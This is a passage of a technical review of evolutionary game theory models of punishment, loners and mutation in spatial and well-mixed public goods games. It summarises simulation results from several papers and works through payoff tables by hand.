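Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó (2011), in *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games*, found that the coexistence of defectors and punishers ends at a cost of about 0.76 and a fine of about 0.52 (converted to the units used here). At higher costs, raising the fine switches the population directly from all defectors to all punishers.

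Helbing and colleagues found no combination of fine and cost at which more than two of their four strategies survived. Non-punishing cooperators survive at higher values of r if the cost of punishing is too high. For example, at r = 4.4 and a fine of 0.1, cooperators coexist with defectors when the cost is 0.3, but punishers replace the cooperators when the cost is 0.1.

Punishers can also crowd out cooperators in groups of 9 to 25 players. They do not need a regular grid, since Helbing and colleagues found similar results when they rewired 99% of the links at random and kept four partners per player. The cycle with loners, by contrast, begins to oscillate when only a few per cent of the links are random. Punishers need a limited number of fixed partners, but they do not need distant regions to be out of phase with each other.

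### After the defectors disappear

A high fine can eliminate the defectors before the cooperators die out. Cooperators and punishers then earn the same, and a player that compares itself with a neighbour copies the neighbour's strategy half the time. Physicists call this the voter model. The borders between the two strategies move at random, and small clusters gradually disappear into larger ones.

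This process is extremely slow, because nothing pushes a border in one direction. Helbing and colleagues ran grids of 400 by 400 cells for up to 10 million steps, and over shorter periods the mixture looked like stable coexistence. They expect the punishers to win, because punishers are in the majority when the defectors disappear. In the voter model, however, a strategy's chance of taking over equals its initial share, so a majority makes their victory likely but not certain. Rare mutations remove most of this uncertainty by supplying new defectors, who again put the cooperators at a disadvantage.

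### Punishers who do not contribute

Punishing defectors need someone to exploit, and in the small region where they coexist with punishers, they exploit the punishers' contributions and help to fine ordinary defectors. At r = 3.5, with a fine of 0.12 and a cost of 0.005, the cooperators were gone after 250 steps and the ordinary defectors after 12,000. A higher fine or a higher cost ends this coexistence, because punishing defectors bear the cost of fining others and are also fined themselves.

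Punishing defectors do better when cooperators can survive without punishment. *Punish, but not too hard* describes a model with cooperators, defectors and punishing defectors at r = 3.8. The cooperators supply the contributions, the punishing defectors keep ordinary defectors away, and the two spread together in an almost constant ratio. Defectors would exploit cooperators that spread alone, and punishing defectors that spread alone would have nobody to exploit.

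This alliance works only if punishing costs less than about 0.095. It also fails if the fine is too high, because punishing defectors fine one another. At a cost of 0.01, cooperators and punishing defectors share the grid until the fine reaches about 2.17. Above that, ordinary defectors return, and above 3.88 the punishing defectors die out, leaving the same mixture of cooperators and defectors as in a game without punishment. But when punishers contribute, a higher fine never reduces cooperation in this model. At a cost of 0.1, a fine of 0.326 is enough to eliminate the defectors.

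Kim and Lee's punishers also do not contribute, but they do not fine one another, so a high fine does not weaken them in this way.

Defectors may also punish cooperators, which is called antisocial punishment. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) adds such players to a grid with cooperators, defectors and punishers. Antisocial punishers do harm only when r is low enough that cooperation depends on punishment and they lose little payoff by punishing compared with the fine. Ordinary defectors limit the harm because they don't lose payoff by punishing. They form a layer around the clusters of prosocial punishers and keep the antisocial punishers away.

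### Punishment through a common pool

Punishers can also contribute to a shared fund for punishing defectors. In *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011), each pool punisher contributes γ in every group, whether or not the group contains defectors. Every defector in a group with at least one pool punisher loses β.

Cooperators now earn more than pool punishers even when there are no defectors. Separate clusters no longer give pool punishers lasting protection, since cooperators invade any cluster they touch. Pool punishers can still survive through cyclic dominance, in which they replace defectors, defectors replace cooperators, and cooperators replace pool punishers.

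At r = 2 and a cost of 0.01, raising the fine leads through four outcomes:

1. Only defectors survive.
2. Defectors and pool punishers coexist.
3. Only pool punishers survive.
4. All three strategies coexist in a cycle.

Within the cycle, a higher fine makes pool punishers rarer because it weakens the defectors, which helps the cooperators, who then replace more punishers. Similarly, in the game with loners, raising the temptation to defect makes defectors rarer.

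The cycle may not appear on a small grid. With r = 2, a cost of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, a random start on a grid with 390 cells a side left only pool punishers. When Szolnoki and colleagues started from large blocks of each strategy instead, all three strategies coexisted. They then put the two final states side by side, and the three-strategy state took over. From a random start, this state appeared reliably only on grids with more than 1,500 cells a side.

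At r = 3.5, the cycle can also break down. At a cost of 0.4 and fines somewhat below 1.30, the shares of the three strategies oscillate more and more widely until one strategy dies out. Pool punishers take over if the cooperators die out first, and defectors take over if the pool punishers do.

*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) examines pool punishers who fine cooperators as well as defectors, and concludes that their institution is sustainable only where it eliminates the cooperators. In the 2011 model, pool punishers survive without fining cooperators, but at many settings they survive only as part of a cycle.

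A grid does not always favour punishing institutions. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) treated the punishment fund as a second public good, multiplying contributions before the group spent them on fines. Both contributors and defectors could set up funds, and each fund also fined those of their own kind who did not pay into it. On a Moore grid of 200 by 200 cells, punishing contributors prevailed over punishing defectors at a much lower r than in a well-mixed population. For many values of r, however, punishment of either kind needed a higher return on the fund than it did without a grid.

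### Individual and pool punishers together

Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó combined cooperators, defectors, individual punishers and pool punishers, and found that the result depended on how strong individual punishment was. They first let each individual punisher impose the full fine β, instead of β/4, and pay the full cost γ for each defector. In this case, pool punishers soon died out at all three values of r studied.

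Individual punishers are not always safe, however. At r = 2 and a cost of 0.8, they gain ground against defectors in a direct contest once the fine exceeds about 1, but if cooperators are present, defectors win at fines up to 1.48. Where defectors and punishers meet, defectors pay heavy fines and punishers pay heavy costs, so a cooperator between them can earn more than either. Cooperators spread along this border in a layer one cell thick and shield the defectors from the punishers. Defectors then advance through the layer, and once the last punishers are gone, they eliminate the cooperators too. At fines between 1.48 and 2.10, the advances and retreats balance and all three strategies coexist, while above 2.10 the punishers win.

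With individual fines and costs at a quarter of the pool's values, all four strategies could coexist without mutation at r = 2, but only in a narrow range of fines and costs. Cooperators were rare, with a share below 10% in the cases that Szolnoki and colleagues examined at a fine of 0.8. At a cost of 0.1, the four strategies coexisted only in part of the range of fines between 0.8 and 0.98. A fine slightly too high for coexistence left only defectors, because the two kinds of punishers undermined each other. Above about 0.98, individual punishers took over.

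Four strategies can therefore survive under imitation even without loners. However, some of the simulations had to start from specially prepared patterns, because random starts did not reach the most stable outcome even on a grid with 7,200 cells a side.

### Punishing harder where cooperation is common

A punisher who meets many defectors bears a high cost and often achieves little. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) tested whether punishers do better by choosing when to punish severely. The grid contained cooperators, defectors, uniform punishers and selective punishers. Selective punishers doubled both the fine and the cost in groups where at least half of the players contributed in one version, and in groups where fewer than half did in the other.

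With r = 2.5 and a cost of 0.4 per defector, defectors lost their dominance at a fine of about 0.46 in the first version and 0.54 in the second. (These fines are per punisher and not divided by four.) Just above 0.46, selective punishers made up about 80% of the population in the first version. In the second, uniform punishers replaced the defectors, and selective punishers almost disappeared.

The costs help explain the difference. In a group with four defectors, a punisher normally pays 1.6, and doubling raises this to 3.2. In a group with one defector, doubling raises the cost only from 0.4 to 0.8. Selective punishers in the first version therefore conserve their payoffs where they are outnumbered and spend them at the edges of cooperative clusters, where a defector is more likely to switch.

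The gap of 15% is between two ways of being selective, and both versions include uniform punishers, although Lee and colleagues describe it as an advantage over uniform punishment. Uniform punishers had the most effect in the second version, so their own threshold may be close to 0.54, but this comparison does not measure it. The gap also depends on the starting pattern. When the grid began as blocks of 20 by 20 cells, the threshold in the second version fell to about 0.51.

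At a fine of 0.5, one run of the first version ended with 7.5% cooperators, 49.5% uniform punishers, 43% selective punishers and no defectors. All three remaining strategies earn the same once the defectors are gone, so the mixture should keep drifting slowly, as in the voter model, although Lee and colleagues call it an equilibrium.

At r = 4, where cooperators can survive without punishers, all four strategies were present at the end of one run with a fine of 0.5 and a cost of 0.9. Cooperators and defectors each made up about half of the population, selective punishers at most about 4%, and uniform punishers 0.1%, or about 40 of the 40,000 cells. The main simulations gave the same thresholds without mutation as with a mutation rate of one in a million.

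### Punishment in pairwise games

Punishers lose more relative to the defector when players meet in pairs than when they meet in groups. A lone defector with four punishers as neighbours loses 4β in pairwise games, and each of those punishers loses γ. If the fine β equals the cost γ, the defector loses four times as much as each neighbour. In the overlapping groups of five, it loses ten times as much as each neighbour, because punishers further away also fine it.

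Even so, a small amount of punishment can be enough for cooperation to win. Amor and Fort (2011), in *Effects of punishment in a mobile population playing the prisoner's dilemma game*, simulated 1,000 players who moved around a plane instead of occupying a grid. Each punishment reduced the punisher's payoff by 1, as much as a player earned from mutual cooperation, and the punished player's payoff by 3. Under conditions where defectors would otherwise have won, cooperation took over when cooperators punished only 10% of the defectors they met. If players also punished in 10% of all other encounters, defection won. If they did so in 5%, cooperation still won, but the unnecessary punishment reduced the average payoff by a fifth.

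On a grid, pairwise punishment does not always eliminate the cooperators. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Social Punishment on Cooperative Behavior in Complex Networks*, used a von Neumann grid of 10,000 players with Nowak and May's payoffs and a punishment cost of 0.1. With a fine of 0.3 and a temptation of 1.05, many small islands of cooperators survived inside one giant cluster of punishers because the cluster shielded them from defectors. At a temptation of 1.25, defectors broke the cluster into pieces.

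The copying rule probably explains why these islands last. In Wang and colleagues' model, players copy a neighbour only if that neighbour earned more. Cooperators and punishers with no defectors nearby earn the same, so neither copies the other and the border between them does not move. Under the noisy rule of Helbing and colleagues, the same border would drift until one strategy disappeared.

*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loners in the usual four strategies with rewarders, who cooperate and pay to raise the payoff of any cooperating partner. Its model uses a 100 by 100 grid with von Neumann neighbourhoods, the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, noisy copying with K = 0.3, and no mutation. Punishing and rewarding have the same cost, and a fine is as large as a reward.

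Defectors survived in every outcome. All four strategies coexisted only when the cost was low and the fines and rewards were large. At a cost of 0.6, cooperation died out when fines and rewards were 0.4 or 1. The payoffs suggest that these fines were too small to deter defection. A player who defects against a punisher earns 5 minus the fine, compared with 3 for cooperating, so defection is more profitable when the fine is below 2. With fines and rewards of 3, some cooperation remained if an outside institution also intervened.

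The best results came when the institution paid a bonus to punishers, alone or together with rewarders, or fined defectors directly. Paying ordinary cooperators did not help. At a cost of 0.6, even fining defectors only slowed the decline, and less than a third of the initial cooperation remained after 100,000 steps. Most of the survivors were punishers and rewarders in compact clusters, while ordinary cooperators had almost disappeared.

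## All four strategies in a well-mixed population

On a grid, clusters protect punishers from cooperators who don't punish. A well-mixed population has no clusters, but loners can help punishers instead. In 2005 James Fowler proposed that punishment becomes established easily if players are free to stay out of the game. Later models confirmed this for finite populations with rare mutation, but in those models the four strategies mostly replace one another in turn. They coexist only when mutation is frequent, and then cooperators are the most common instead of punishers.

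### The game

Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, in *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007), put Fowler's idea into a public goods game. They draw groups of N = 5 players at random from a population of M = 100, with r = 3 and a loner payoff of σ = 1. Each punisher contributes and fines every defector in the group β = 1, at a cost to itself of γ = 0.3 per defector. If only one player wants to take part, there is no game and that player earns the loner payoff.

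In a group where S players take part, among them n_C cooperators, n_D defectors and n_P punishers, the payoffs are:

- cooperator: 3(n_C + n_P)/S − 1
- punisher: 3(n_C + n_P)/S − 1 − 0.3n_D
- defector: 3(n_C + n_P)/S − n_P

Loners reduce the amount punishers lose by punishing. A punisher in a group with four defectors loses 1.6, of which 1.2 comes from fining them. If three of the four were loners instead, the punisher would lose only 0.3 from fining and earn 0.2 overall.

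Fowler's model favoured punishers, but Hauert and colleagues objected to two of its assumptions. A single cooperator could play the public goods game alone, and punishers fined cooperators for failing to punish even when there were no defectors, and so no way to notice that failure.

Without these assumptions, the outcome in an infinitely large population with no mutation depends on where the population starts. According to the summary of earlier work in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues, 2009), the population either cycles among cooperators, defectors and loners without any punishers, or settles into a mixture of only cooperators and punishers. Small changes to the model can change these outcomes. In a finite population, however, chance can move the population from one outcome to the other, so one can calculate how much time it spends in each.

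### Rare mutation and the four pure states

When mutation is rare enough, each new strategy dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears. Traulsen and colleagues give the condition as μM² much smaller than 1, where μ is the mutation rate and M is the population size. For 100 players, this means a mutation rate well below one in 10,000. The population then almost always has a single strategy and occasionally switches to another. These switches form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one.

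The chain is simplest under strict imitation. A randomly chosen player compares itself with another, copies it if the other earns more, keeps its own strategy if the other earns less, and tosses a coin if they earn the same. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, work out the chance that a single mutant takes over. The table adds the payoffs for the game above:

| Population | Mutant | Mutant earns | Others earn about | Chance of taking over |
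|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | Defector | 2.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperators | Punisher | 2 | 2 | 1/M |
| Cooperators | Loner | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Defectors | Loner | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Defectors | Cooperator | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Defectors | Punisher | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Loners | Cooperator or punisher | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Loners | Defector | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Punishers | Cooperator | 2 | 2 | 1/M |
| Punishers | Defector | −1.6 | 2 | 0 |
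| Punishers | Loner | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Chance alone determines whether cooperators or punishers take over, as in the voter model, so a single mutant takes over with probability 1/M, its initial share of the population.

Among loners, as on the grid, a single contributor is as likely to disappear as to be joined by a second. Two contributors earn 2 each when they are in the same group. This happens in only about 4% of a player's groups, so they average 1.04. That is slightly more than loners earn, and strict imitators respond to any difference, so contributors can spread. Two defectors who meet earn nothing, so defectors cannot spread among loners.

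A punisher cannot directly take over a population of defectors, but a loner can. Cooperators and punishers can then invade the population of loners equally easily. Traulsen and Hauert call staying out of the game an escape hatch from mutual defection.

Punishers predominate because other strategies rarely replace them. Each mutation produces one of the other three strategies with equal probability. A population of cooperators, defectors or loners therefore lasts about three mutations on average. A population of punishers lasts 3M mutations, or 300 when M = 100, because only cooperators can replace it, and only by chance.

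Once that happens, defectors replace the cooperators and loners replace the defectors. Half the time punishers come next, and otherwise cooperators return for another round. On average there are about two rounds of nine mutations each between one period of punishers and the next, so punishers hold the population for about 300 out of every 318 mutations. The exact shares of time are

punishers: (M + 2)/(M + 8)
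cooperators, defectors and loners: 2/(M + 8) each.

In a population of M = 100, punishers predominate 94.4% of the time, and cooperators, defectors and loners 1.9% each. The punishers' share falls to 79% in a population of 20 and rises to 99.4% in one of 1,000.

This result requires both loners and punishers. Without punishers, the population cycles through cooperators, defectors and loners, spending 25%, 25% and 50% of the time in each state respectively. Loners last twice as long as the other two because only half of the cooperators who appear among them succeed. Without loners, a population of punishers eventually drifts to cooperation, defectors take over, and no other strategy can replace them. On a grid, by contrast, punishers can win without loners.

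### Why it matters that punishers contribute

Under strict imitation, the shares depend on M but not on r, σ, β or γ, as long as the payoffs keep the same ranking. The same chain therefore describes a pairwise prisoner's dilemma, provided the fine β exceeds the cost c of cooperating.

The chain changes if punishers do not contribute, as in Kim and Lee's model. With the pairwise payoffs b = 3, c = 1, β = 2, γ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and with a loner's partner also earning σ, two such punishers earn nothing when they meet, so they cannot spread among loners. They can exploit and replace cooperators, but loners then replace the punishers.

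These punishers occupy the same place in the cycle as defectors. Either defectors or punishers can replace cooperators, loners replace both, and only cooperators replace loners. When these transitions balance, the population spends four sevenths of the time (57%) as loners and 14% as each of the other strategies. The option to stay out helps punishers become established only if they earn more with each other than loners do.

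### The 72% result

Hauert and colleagues used a less strict copying rule, in which players are more likely to imitate someone who earns more, with a probability that rises linearly with the payoff. Even a strategy with a clear advantage often dies out by chance while it is rare. With M = 100, the shares of time in the limit of rare mutation are:

| | Punishers | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
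|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four strategies | 72% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| No loners | 0% | 0% | 100% | – |
| No punishers | – | 39% | 13% | 48% |
| Punishers also fine loners | 40% | 24% | 8% | 28% |

Punishers make up the population for less of the time than the 94% under strict imitation, because populations of the other strategies last longer. A defector has only an 8% chance of taking over a population of cooperators, and a loner has a 25% chance of taking over a population of defectors. A cooperator and a punisher each have a 7% chance of taking over a population of loners. A cooperator still has a 1% chance of taking over a population of punishers. A population of punishers therefore still lasts for about 300 mutations, but a population of cooperators now lasts for about 33, one of loners for about 21 and one of defectors for about 12.

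All these percentages are shares of time. When all four strategies are available, the population at any one moment usually consists of 100 punishers, sometimes of 100 cooperators, and hardly ever of a mixture of all four. On a grid, by contrast, different strategies coexist by occupying different regions at the same time.

A simulation with a mutation rate of 0.001 shows this sequence. Cooperators, defectors and loners replace one another until punishers become established while loners are common and groups are small. In longer runs, cooperators occasionally drift in and the cycle restarts before punishers return. In the compulsory game, defectors take over in the long run even if everyone starts as a punisher.

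Harsher punishment can reduce the punishers' share. When punishers also fine loners, a punisher's chance of taking over a population of loners falls from 7% to 0.5%, because the first punisher loses payoff by fining everyone it meets. Fining cooperators who do not punish makes almost no difference, because they can be identified only when the group includes a defector, and cooperators, defectors and punishers are rarely present at the same time.

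### Frequent mutation

Traulsen and colleagues then raised the mutation rate in the game with strict imitation. Mutation replaces a revision in this model, so with d strategies each one keeps a share of at least μ/d. With four strategies and μ = 0.2, for example, each strategy keeps at least 5% of the players. When μM is much larger than 1, all strategies are always present.

Such high rates are unrealistic for genetic mutation, but Traulsen and colleagues consider mutation rates above 10% reasonable for people trying out different behaviour. They point out that about 20% of people cooperate in compulsory public goods experiments without punishment, although defecting always pays more.

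Frequent mutation reverses the roles of cooperators and punishers. In a large population playing the compulsory game, let p be the share of punishers and q the share of defectors. A contributor gets back 3/5 of each unit and so loses 0.4. A defector meets 4p punishers on average and loses 4p in fines, so cooperators earn more than defectors when p is above 10%. Punishers earn 1.2q less than cooperators, and mutation keeps q above zero.

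With three strategies, a mutation rate above 0.3 keeps punishers above 10% however low their payoff. Cooperators then earn the most, because punishers pay to impose the fines that protect cooperators. At a rate of about 0.2, Traulsen and colleagues found two stable mixtures, one mostly cooperators and the other mostly defectors, and the population can move between them by chance. At 0.5, only the first remained.

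The size of their lead follows from the balance between imitation and mutation. Suppose one strategy earns more than all the others and has a share x. Imitation raises this share at a rate of (1 − μ)x(1 − x), since the strategy gains a player whenever a player using another strategy compares themselves with one of its users. Mutation pulls the share towards 1/d at a rate of μ(1/d − x). At μ = 0.5, the two effects cancel when x² = 1/d.

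With three strategies, the population settles at a calculated mix of about 58% cooperators, 24% punishers and 18% defectors. Adding loners changes the mix to 50% cooperators, 21% punishers, 16% defectors and 13% loners. At this mutation rate, the payoffs determine which strategy leads, but its share depends only on the number of strategies.

Loners thus hardly affect the outcome, although they are decisive when mutation is rare. The population no longer needs them to escape general defection, because it never consists only of defectors. Punishers now make cooperation possible, although they earn less than the cooperators they protect. Traulsen and colleagues note that this agrees with laboratory experiments in which people who punish do not come out ahead.

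The copying rule may affect which strategy leads. Using a less strict rule, Hauert and colleagues reported that punishers prevailed in the compulsory game at high mutation rates. They reasoned that a steady supply of defectors keeps punishers active and prevents cooperators from undermining them. In the calculation above, however, the defectors cause punishers to fall behind cooperators.

### Loners when payoffs matter little

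A similar reversal occurs without punishers. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, studied weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. All n strategies are then about equally common on average, and the question is which are slightly more common than 1/n. If a_ij is what strategy i earns against strategy j, strategy k is more common than average when

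L_k + MμH_k > 0,

where

L_k = (1/n) Σ_i (a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii)
H_k = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (a_kj − a_ij).

L_k determines the outcome when mutation is rare. It compares strategy k with each of the others in turn, as if only those two were present. When mutation is frequent, the outcome is determined by H_k, which compares strategy k's payoff with the average payoff when all strategies are equally common.

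In Antal and colleagues' example, a cooperator earns 10 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a defector earns 11 and 2. Loners and anyone who meets them earn 0. These loners do worse than defectors, so there is no rock-paper-scissors cycle. Without loners, defectors are more common than cooperators at every mutation rate. With them, the values are:

| | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
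|---|---|---|---|
| L (rare mutation) | 8/3 | 4/3 | −4 |
| H (frequent mutation) | 1 | 5/3 | −8/3 |

Cooperators are the most common strategy when Mμ is below 2, and defectors when it is above 2. In a population of 100, this threshold corresponds to a mutation rate of 2%.

When mutation is rare, cooperators gain from their contests with loners, because two cooperators earn 10 together and two defectors earn only 2. This gain outweighs the cooperators' small disadvantage against defectors. When mutation is frequent, everyone meets all three strategies equally often, and cooperators earn an average of 3.67 while defectors earn 4.33.

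The effect is small by assumption. If payoffs were as weak as in Antal and colleagues' simulation of another game, rare mutation would give about 37% cooperators, 35% defectors and 27% loners.

### Which mutations are possible

All these models assume that every strategy mutates into every other with the same probability. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, questioned this assumption. Loners may hesitate to join a risky game, for example, and in biology, living together may require several genetic changes. They made mutations from loners to the other strategies rarer than other mutations.

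In the chain for strict imitation, this only lengthens the periods in which everyone is a loner. If these mutations are k times rarer, the population consists entirely of loners for a fraction 2k/(M + 6 + 2k) of the time. With M = 100, raising k from 1 to 10 increases this share from 1.9% to 16%, while punishers still hold the population 81% of the time. The loners' share exceeds half once k is above 53. In a population of 20, the threshold is only 13, because the periods in which everyone is a punisher are shorter.

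Punishers thus still succeed when players are moderately reluctant to take part, but not when they are extremely reluctant. Their success is more fragile in small populations. García and Traulsen also show that for two strategies and any finite strength of selection, sufficiently unequal mutation rates can reverse any disadvantage in the game, even when both rates are very small.

The same study also included a larger set of 24 strategies. Each player cooperates, defects or stays out, and decides separately for cooperators, defectors and loners whether to punish them. When any strategy could mutate into any other, cooperators who punished only defectors were still the most common, but no strategy had an overwhelming share. In a second version, a mutation could change only one of the four decisions, so each strategy had 5 possible mutants instead of 23. Cooperators who punished only defectors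 remained among the most common strategies, but loners who never punished anyone became much more common.

### When players can punish cooperators

The choice of strategies also affects the result under frequent mutation. Two of the original four strategies contribute and only one defects, so random switching alone produces twice as many contributors as defectors. None of the four strategies punishes contributors, although people in experiments sometimes punish them. In *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics*, Hauser, Nowak and Rand added this antisocial punishment to the model of Traulsen and colleagues.

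They first considered the compulsory game at mutation rates close to 1, where cooperators, defectors and punishers are about equally common. A defector loses 1.33 in fines on average. Contributing costs 0.4, and punishers pay another 0.4 to fine defectors, so the two contributing strategies lose 0.6 on average. Cooperation therefore has an advantage.

With antisocial punishment there are eight strategies. Half of them punish cooperators and half punish defectors, so every player loses about 2 in fines whatever it does. Cooperators and defectors also lose the same amount on average by punishing others. The only remaining difference between their payoffs is the 0.4 that cooperators lose by contributing, as in a game without punishment.

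Hauser and colleagues then simulated 100 players for 10 million generations at lower mutation rates, with the same values of r, β and γ. With all forms of punishment available, cooperation never had an advantage in either the compulsory or the voluntary game. Changing how strongly payoffs influenced copying did not change this result when mutation was frequent.

How the model treats loners affects the result. In one version of the voluntary game, loners can neither punish nor be punished, which leaves four kinds of cooperator, four kinds of defector and one kind of loner. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, argue that this may be the most sensible version for a group hunt, since people who stay at home cannot observe who contributes. They report that these nine strategies give the same level of cooperation as the original four when selection is strong,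 whereas cooperation collapses when all 24 strategies are included.

The payoffs suggest why. If loners can punish cooperators, a single cooperator among them receives four fines in every group and dies out before a second one appears, so the population cannot move from defection through loners to cooperation. With nine strategies, loners do not punish newcomers, and this transition remains possible.

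Frequent mutation removes this advantage. Hauser and colleagues found that punishment then made cooperation rarer in the game with nine strategies. When all nine are equally common, each cooperator and defector loses about 1.8 in fines, while loners lose nothing. The results for the voluntary game are therefore:

| Who can punish whom | Rare mutation | Frequent mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Only contributors punish, and only defectors (4 strategies) | Punishers predominate | Cooperators lead |
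| Everyone who takes part can punish anyone else who does (9 strategies) | High cooperation persists | Cooperation at a disadvantage |
| Everyone can punish everyone, loners included (24 strategies) | Cooperation collapses | Cooperation at a disadvantage |

The rare-mutation result is therefore more robust, as long as loners take no part in the game or the punishment. The cooperators' lead under frequent mutation depends on a model that excludes antisocial punishment.

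## Four strategies on a Moore grid without mutation

On a Moore grid where players choose best replies, all four strategies can coexist without mutation, whereas in a well-mixed population of imitators they coexist only when mutation is frequent. Kim and Lee's model is simple enough that one can work out by hand which arrangements last. In this model, cooperators survive only where they have both defectors and punishers as neighbours.

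### Rules and payoffs

Kim and Lee place players on a 50 by 50 torus. Their tables give results for 1,000 players, which made the grid comparable with other networks. In each step, a player revises its strategy with probability p and adopts the best reply to its eight neighbours, breaking ties at random. Kim and Lee ran each setting 30 times for 10,000 steps, giving each player a new random strategy at the start of each run.

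For a player with n_C cooperators, n_D defectors and n_P punishers among its neighbours, the payoffs are:

- cooperator: 100n_C − 5(n_C + n_D + n_P)
- defector: 100n_C − βn_P
- loner: 8 × 12.5 = 100
- punisher: 100n_C − γn_D

Every player except a loner receives 100 from each cooperating neighbour. The strategies differ in what they lose through contributions, fines (β) and the cost of punishing (γ). A loner earns as much as a player with exactly one cooperating neighbour and no losses.

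The paper's text and a figure caption give a fine of 150 and a punishing cost of 50, but a table of parameters lists 50 and 15. Kim and Lee state that the most a cooperator can pay, 8 × 5 = 40, must be smaller than both the fine and the punishing cost. A punishing cost of 15 violates this condition, so the following calculations use 150 and 50.

The second inconsistency is that a cooperator also loses 5 for a loner neighbour in the payoff matrix, but not in the formula. With a fine of 150 and a punishing cost of 50, this doesn't change which strategy is best, because a cooperator never loses more than 40 in either version.

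### The best reply in every neighbourhood

A player with no cooperating neighbours should stay out, since the other three strategies earn nothing or less. With one cooperating neighbour, defecting or punishing can at most equal the loner's 100, and cooperating earns 95 or less. With two or more, cooperating earns at least 200 − 40 = 160, so staying out is no longer the best choice. What matters then is whether there are defectors and punishers nearby:

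| Cooperating neighbours | Defectors nearby | Punishers nearby | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any number | Any number | Stay out |
| One | Yes | Yes | Stay out |
| One | Yes | No | Stay out or defect (tie) |
| One | No | Yes | Stay out or punish (tie) |
| One | No | No | Stay out, defect or punish (tie) |
| Two or more | Yes | No | Defect |
| Two or more | No | Yes | Punish |
| Two or more | Yes | Yes | Cooperate |
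| Two or more | No | No | Defect or punish (tie) |

Cooperating always involves some loss, so a player who can defect or punish without loss will do that instead. A defector loses 150 if one punisher is nearby, and a punisher loses 50 if one defector is nearby. A cooperator loses at most 40, so cooperating is the way to take part with the smallest loss only when both a punisher and a defector are nearby.

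The exact fine and punishing cost do not matter as long as both exceed 40. A lower punishing cost can reduce cooperation, because these punishers do not contribute. If the fine is 50 and the punishing cost is 15, a player whose neighbours include at least two cooperators, exactly one defector and at least one punisher does best by punishing. With two defectors, cooperating is best only if fewer than six neighbours take part in the game. With three or more, cooperating is always best.

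Every entry in the table also holds if defectors and punishers swap places. The two strategies should therefore be about equally common after a random start with equal shares, even though the fine is three times the cost of punishing.

### A band that does not change

Suppose one column of defectors, one of cooperators and one of punishers lie side by side and run all the way round the torus, with loners everywhere else. The table shows what a player in each position would earn from each strategy, with the best payoff in bold:

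| Player's position | Neighbours | Cooperate | Defect | Stay out | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defector column | 3 C, 2 D, 3 L | 275 | **300** | 100 | 200 |
| Cooperator column | 2 C, 3 D, 3 P | **160** | −250 | 100 | 50 |
| Punisher column | 3 C, 2 P, 3 L | 275 | 0 | 100 | **300** |
| Loner beside the defectors | 3 D, 5 L | −15 | 0 | **100** | −150 |
| Loner beside the punishers | 3 P, 5 L | −15 | −450 | **100** | 0 |
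| Loner further away | 8 L | 0 | 0 | **100** | 0 |

Every player is already playing its best reply and there are no ties, so no player changes strategy. This holds at every revision probability and also with the lower values of 50 and 15, although a cooperator then earns only 5 more than it would by punishing.

The cooperators earn far less than the defectors and punishers beside them, who exploit them from both sides. They still would not benefit from changing strategy, because a cooperator who defected would have three punishers as neighbours, and one who punished would lose payoff by punishing three defectors.

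No one is fined in this arrangement, because no defector is next to a punisher, and the same must be true of any frozen state. A player with both a defector and a punisher as neighbours does best by cooperating or staying out. A defector next to a punisher therefore always has a reason to change strategy. If few of its neighbours cooperate, it should stay out, and if several do, it does best by punishing or cooperating. Punishers keep the cooperators from switching only through the threat of fines.

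The defectors and punishers also separate the cooperators from the loners. A loner who touched two cooperators would earn more by joining the game, but the loners beside the band touch none. The band therefore neither grows nor shrinks.

### Smaller islands

A band does not have to run round the whole grid. The following island can survive in a sea of loners:

```
·  P  P  P  P  ·
P  C  C  C  C  P
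P  C  D  D  C  P
P  C  C  C  C  P
·  P  P  P  P  ·
```

Each of the two defectors has seven cooperating neighbours, one defecting neighbour and no punishers nearby, so defecting is best. Every cooperator has at least two cooperating neighbours and touches both a defector and a punisher. Each punisher marked P has at least two cooperating neighbours and no defectors nearby.

The four cells marked with dots each touch one cooperator, so staying out and punishing both earn 100. Players in these cells switch at random between the two whenever they revise, but their choice does not affect any neighbour's best reply, so the rest of the island stays the same.

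Swapping the defectors and punishers gives a second kind of island, with two punishers in the middle and defectors around the edge. With a fine of 50 and a punishing cost of 15, only the second kind survives. Each of its cooperators has at least three defectors nearby, so punishing would cost it at least 45, while cooperating costs at most 40. In the first kind, cooperators have only one or two defectors nearby, so punishing would cost them at most 30, less than they pay to cooperate.

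The best replies also suggest how such patterns form. Suppose everyone cooperates and only a few players revise their strategies at a time. The first to revise could earn 800 by either defecting or punishing, so it picks one at random. Its neighbours then do best by copying its choice, so patches of defectors and patches of punishers spread among the cooperators.

Inside a patch, players soon have no cooperating neighbours and become loners. But where a patch of defectors approaches a patch of punishers, players near both do best by cooperating. This produces the same sequence as in the band: loners, defectors, cooperators, punishers and loners again. When two patches of the same kind meet, no cooperators remain between them, and the players there become loners.

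### What happens if one ingredient is missing

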